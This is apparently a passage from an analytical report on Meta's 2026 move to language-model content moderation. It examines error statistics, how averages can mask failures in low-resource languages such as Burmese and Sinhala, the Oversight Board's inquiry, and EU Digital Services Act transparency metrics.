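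In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta wanted models to handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of the year, but only for certain types of content. Some coverage, including *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), left out that limit. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

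The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers, so they may have learned the reviewers' mistakes too. The Oversight Board had warned about this risk in the Iranian protest video case. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to better quality.

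In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements could be true if many users never reach that final decision.

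On 25 November, The Guardian published complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who said that even people who know someone at Meta find it hard to reach anyone who can help with a difficult case. It also reports that some moderation teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) instead says that some teams were cut by half or two-thirds, which would leave some with only a third of their former staff.

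The employees were anonymous and gave no error rates, so their complaints can't show how common the mistakes are. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may come from more people reporting to the group, since it can count only the cases it hears about.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" when acting against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. The Financial Times had reported the same figures in June.

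### An average can improve while one language gets worse

Meta's two figures together are better evidence than a single accuracy score. A system that just flagged more posts would find more violations, but it would usually wrongly remove more posts too. If both results improved on the same test, the models were probably better than the human reviewers overall.

They could still be worse in some languages. Suppose that Meta tests people and a model on 10,000 decisions, of which 9,000 concern English posts and 1,000 concern Burmese ones. (These numbers are invented.)

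| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 670 (7.4%) |
| Burmese | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than the people, as in Meta's statement, but twice as many in Burmese. The average depends on each language's share of the decisions:

average error rate = (English share × English error rate) + (Burmese share × Burmese error rate)

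The smaller a language's share of moderation decisions, the less its errors affect the average error rate. If 1% of decisions concerned Burmese posts, the error rate for those posts could rise from 10% to 50% and add only 0.4 percentage points to the average.

The same thing can happen with types of content. A large improvement on scams could outweigh a decline on harassment, and Meta has relied on people much more for harassment than for scams. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of posts Facebook removed in the European Union in the first half of 2025 and how many of those removals were automated.

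| Type of violation | Posts removed | Share of removals that were automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

The joke about the beaten woman was a bullying case, and Meta's reviewers treated the Iranian caption as a threat of violence. People still made most of the removal decisions in both categories in 2025. If language models replace these reviewers, they will take over many of the decisions that depend most on context. None of the specific results Meta published in March covered either category.

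Before launching a system, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers follow a bad rule, such as removing any post with a threat and a target, a model that makes the same mistake will appear correct. In languages that had few or no reviewers, Meta may also lack experienced people to compare the model with, so the languages that gain the most coverage may be the hardest to test.

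Meta also estimates in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If people produced 200 billion pieces, that could still mean nearly 200 million mistakes. The estimate is a share of everything posted, most of which nobody would consider removing. The share of removals that were wrong would be more useful to a user whose post was taken down.

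Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. This could make errors harder to notice. If one model misses a Burmese insult, a similar model that counts the remaining insults may miss it too, and Meta's figures would then show less abuse than there is.

### Languages that almost nobody reviewed

For some languages, the realistic alternative to review by a language model is no review at all. The Iraqi post stayed up because Meta's system closed three reports about it without review. In Sri Lanka, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala around the time of the anti-Muslim riots in 2018, according to a consultancy that Meta hired. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital-rights groups, cites this finding. A model could at least have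 read the country's posts during the riots, which were too many for two people.

In the eleven-language test, one guard model missed most implicit hate in Arabic. Where nobody reviews the posts in the queue, even a model like that would still catch some hate, though it would also flag some harmless posts.

Speed is another argument for using language models as reviewers. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) warned in March that Meta's delays in moderating content could contribute to violence, after a rise in inflammatory posts before the country's February election. JURIST's *Amnesty International warns Meta policies may fuel violence in Bangladesh* reports that Bangladesh's telecommunications regulator also criticised the delays and asked Meta to strengthen moderation in Bengali. A model that reads Bengali well could address both complaints. The Oversight Board says language models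 could also give users better explanations of decisions and spare human reviewers from some disturbing material.

APC fears that Meta will lose the people who understand local dangers, noting that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including on the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. Meta says that people will continue to make the most complex decisions, but someone or something first has to recognise that a post is complex. In the Korean test of models working with people, most of the mistakes were never sent to a person.

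Much of APC's evidence concerns women. In Pakistan, the journalist Asma Shirazi has faced sexualised smear campaigns and threats of rape and death, and a deepfake of the politician Azma Bukhari led to widespread abuse in 2024. APC says that many abusive Urdu posts stay up even after users report them. It also describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 anti-Muslim ads in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14, and three more after minor changes.

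These failures, like the best-known ones, came before Meta's 2026 rollout. In Myanmar, hateful posts about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on Facebook before and during the military's 2017 attacks, which forced more than 700,000 people to flee. Human rights groups made similar complaints about Facebook during the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that Meta had put English-speaking markets first and that its classifiers did badly in other languages. These cases show that poor moderation in a language with few reviewers can have far worse consequences than the language's small share of an average suggests, though they don't show that language models will do worse than the systems they replace.

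A newer test in Myanmar is harder to interpret. DVB's *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) reports that the group Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 hateful Facebook posts for a month. Facebook removed 132 of them before the group reported them. The group then reported the other 100, and Facebook accepted three of the reports, rejected 89 and left eight unanswered. After appeals, 36% of the 232 posts were still up at the end of the month.

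Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and rejections of appeals came after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Meta's system closed some reports automatically to clear a backlog, much as it had with the Iraqi post. If so, neither a human nor a machine misread these posts. The group also chose the posts by the standards of international law. Meta's rules may differ, so some of the rejections could have been correct under them.

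The hateful Facebook posts that the group monitored would be hard for a language model to review. Only 1% openly called for violence, while 75% contained slurs or mocked people's identity and 61% blamed a whole group for the acts of some of its members.

A policy change will make it hard to compare results from before and after the move to language models. In January 2025, Meta cut back automated enforcement to reduce wrongful removals. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, and its removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. Wrongful removals usually fall when a company removes far fewer posts, whatever technology it uses.

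### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced that it was studying how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for evidence on how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how companies should audit the results. It also asks for research on languages with little text online. The final report will offer guidance to all companies that use language models for moderation.

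The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that outside researchers can't. But confidentiality limits what others can learn from the inquiry unless the Board or Meta publishes the figures behind its conclusions. In March, the Board's co-chairs urged Meta to share test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

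### Which languages must platforms report on?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to report on their moderation. Under Article 42(2)(c), they must give indicators of accuracy for their automated systems "broken down by each official language of the Member States". The same article requires them to list their human moderators by language and describe their linguistic expertise. These reports would therefore show if a platform had a shortage of moderators for Slovenian like the one for Sinhala.

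Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 gives the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. That share was highest for Maltese (24.7%), Italian (23.1%), Spanish (20.6%) and Dutch (20.3%), and lowest for Slovenian (5.9%) and Romanian (6.0%). English was at 10.7%. A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the high rates in Italian and Spanish. Italians may appeal more often than Slovenians. Meta warns that some reversals don't correct errors and that some errors are never reversed. The measure also leaves out abuse that the system missed.

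Newer reports follow a common template that requires more measures, and platforms published the first ones in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Two of the measures in the template are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are violations
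- recall = 1 − miss rate, the share of violations that the system flags

| Platform | How it broke down the results | Precision, overall | Recall, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| X | 7 languages | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| TikTok | By country | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.94 | 0.95 |
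| YouTube (users' content) | By country | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| Pinterest | Neither | 0.96 | 0.93 |

(In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues put LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.)

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.00, although its systems missed 48% of violations. This is possible because violations are rare. If 100 posts in 100,000 break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall catches 52, misses 48 and wrongly flags about two. It makes about 50 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. A platform could therefore report an accuracy of 1.00 in every language while missing half of the violations.

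The platforms probably didn't all measure the same thing. YouTube's figure would mean that its systems found about one in 670 violations, which is hard to believe, and YouTube reported a recall of nearly 1 for ads. The figures also cover automated moderation in general, so they can't show how language models perform. Platforms' records of individual decisions don't show this either. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no individual decision as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it made them on the day the posts appeared.

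Even perfect compliance would leave large gaps. The template covers the EU's 24 official languages, so it leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which many people in the EU speak, as well as Persian, Hindi, Bengali, Hausa and Burmese. It treats each language as a single unit, so a good score for Portuguese in the EU doesn't show how well a system handles posts from Brazil. Posts whose only violation is in an image don't count towards the accuracy of any language, according to Checkstep's *User Languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post from a company that sells moderation software. A humiliating photograph of a woman would therefore count only if its caption was also abusive.
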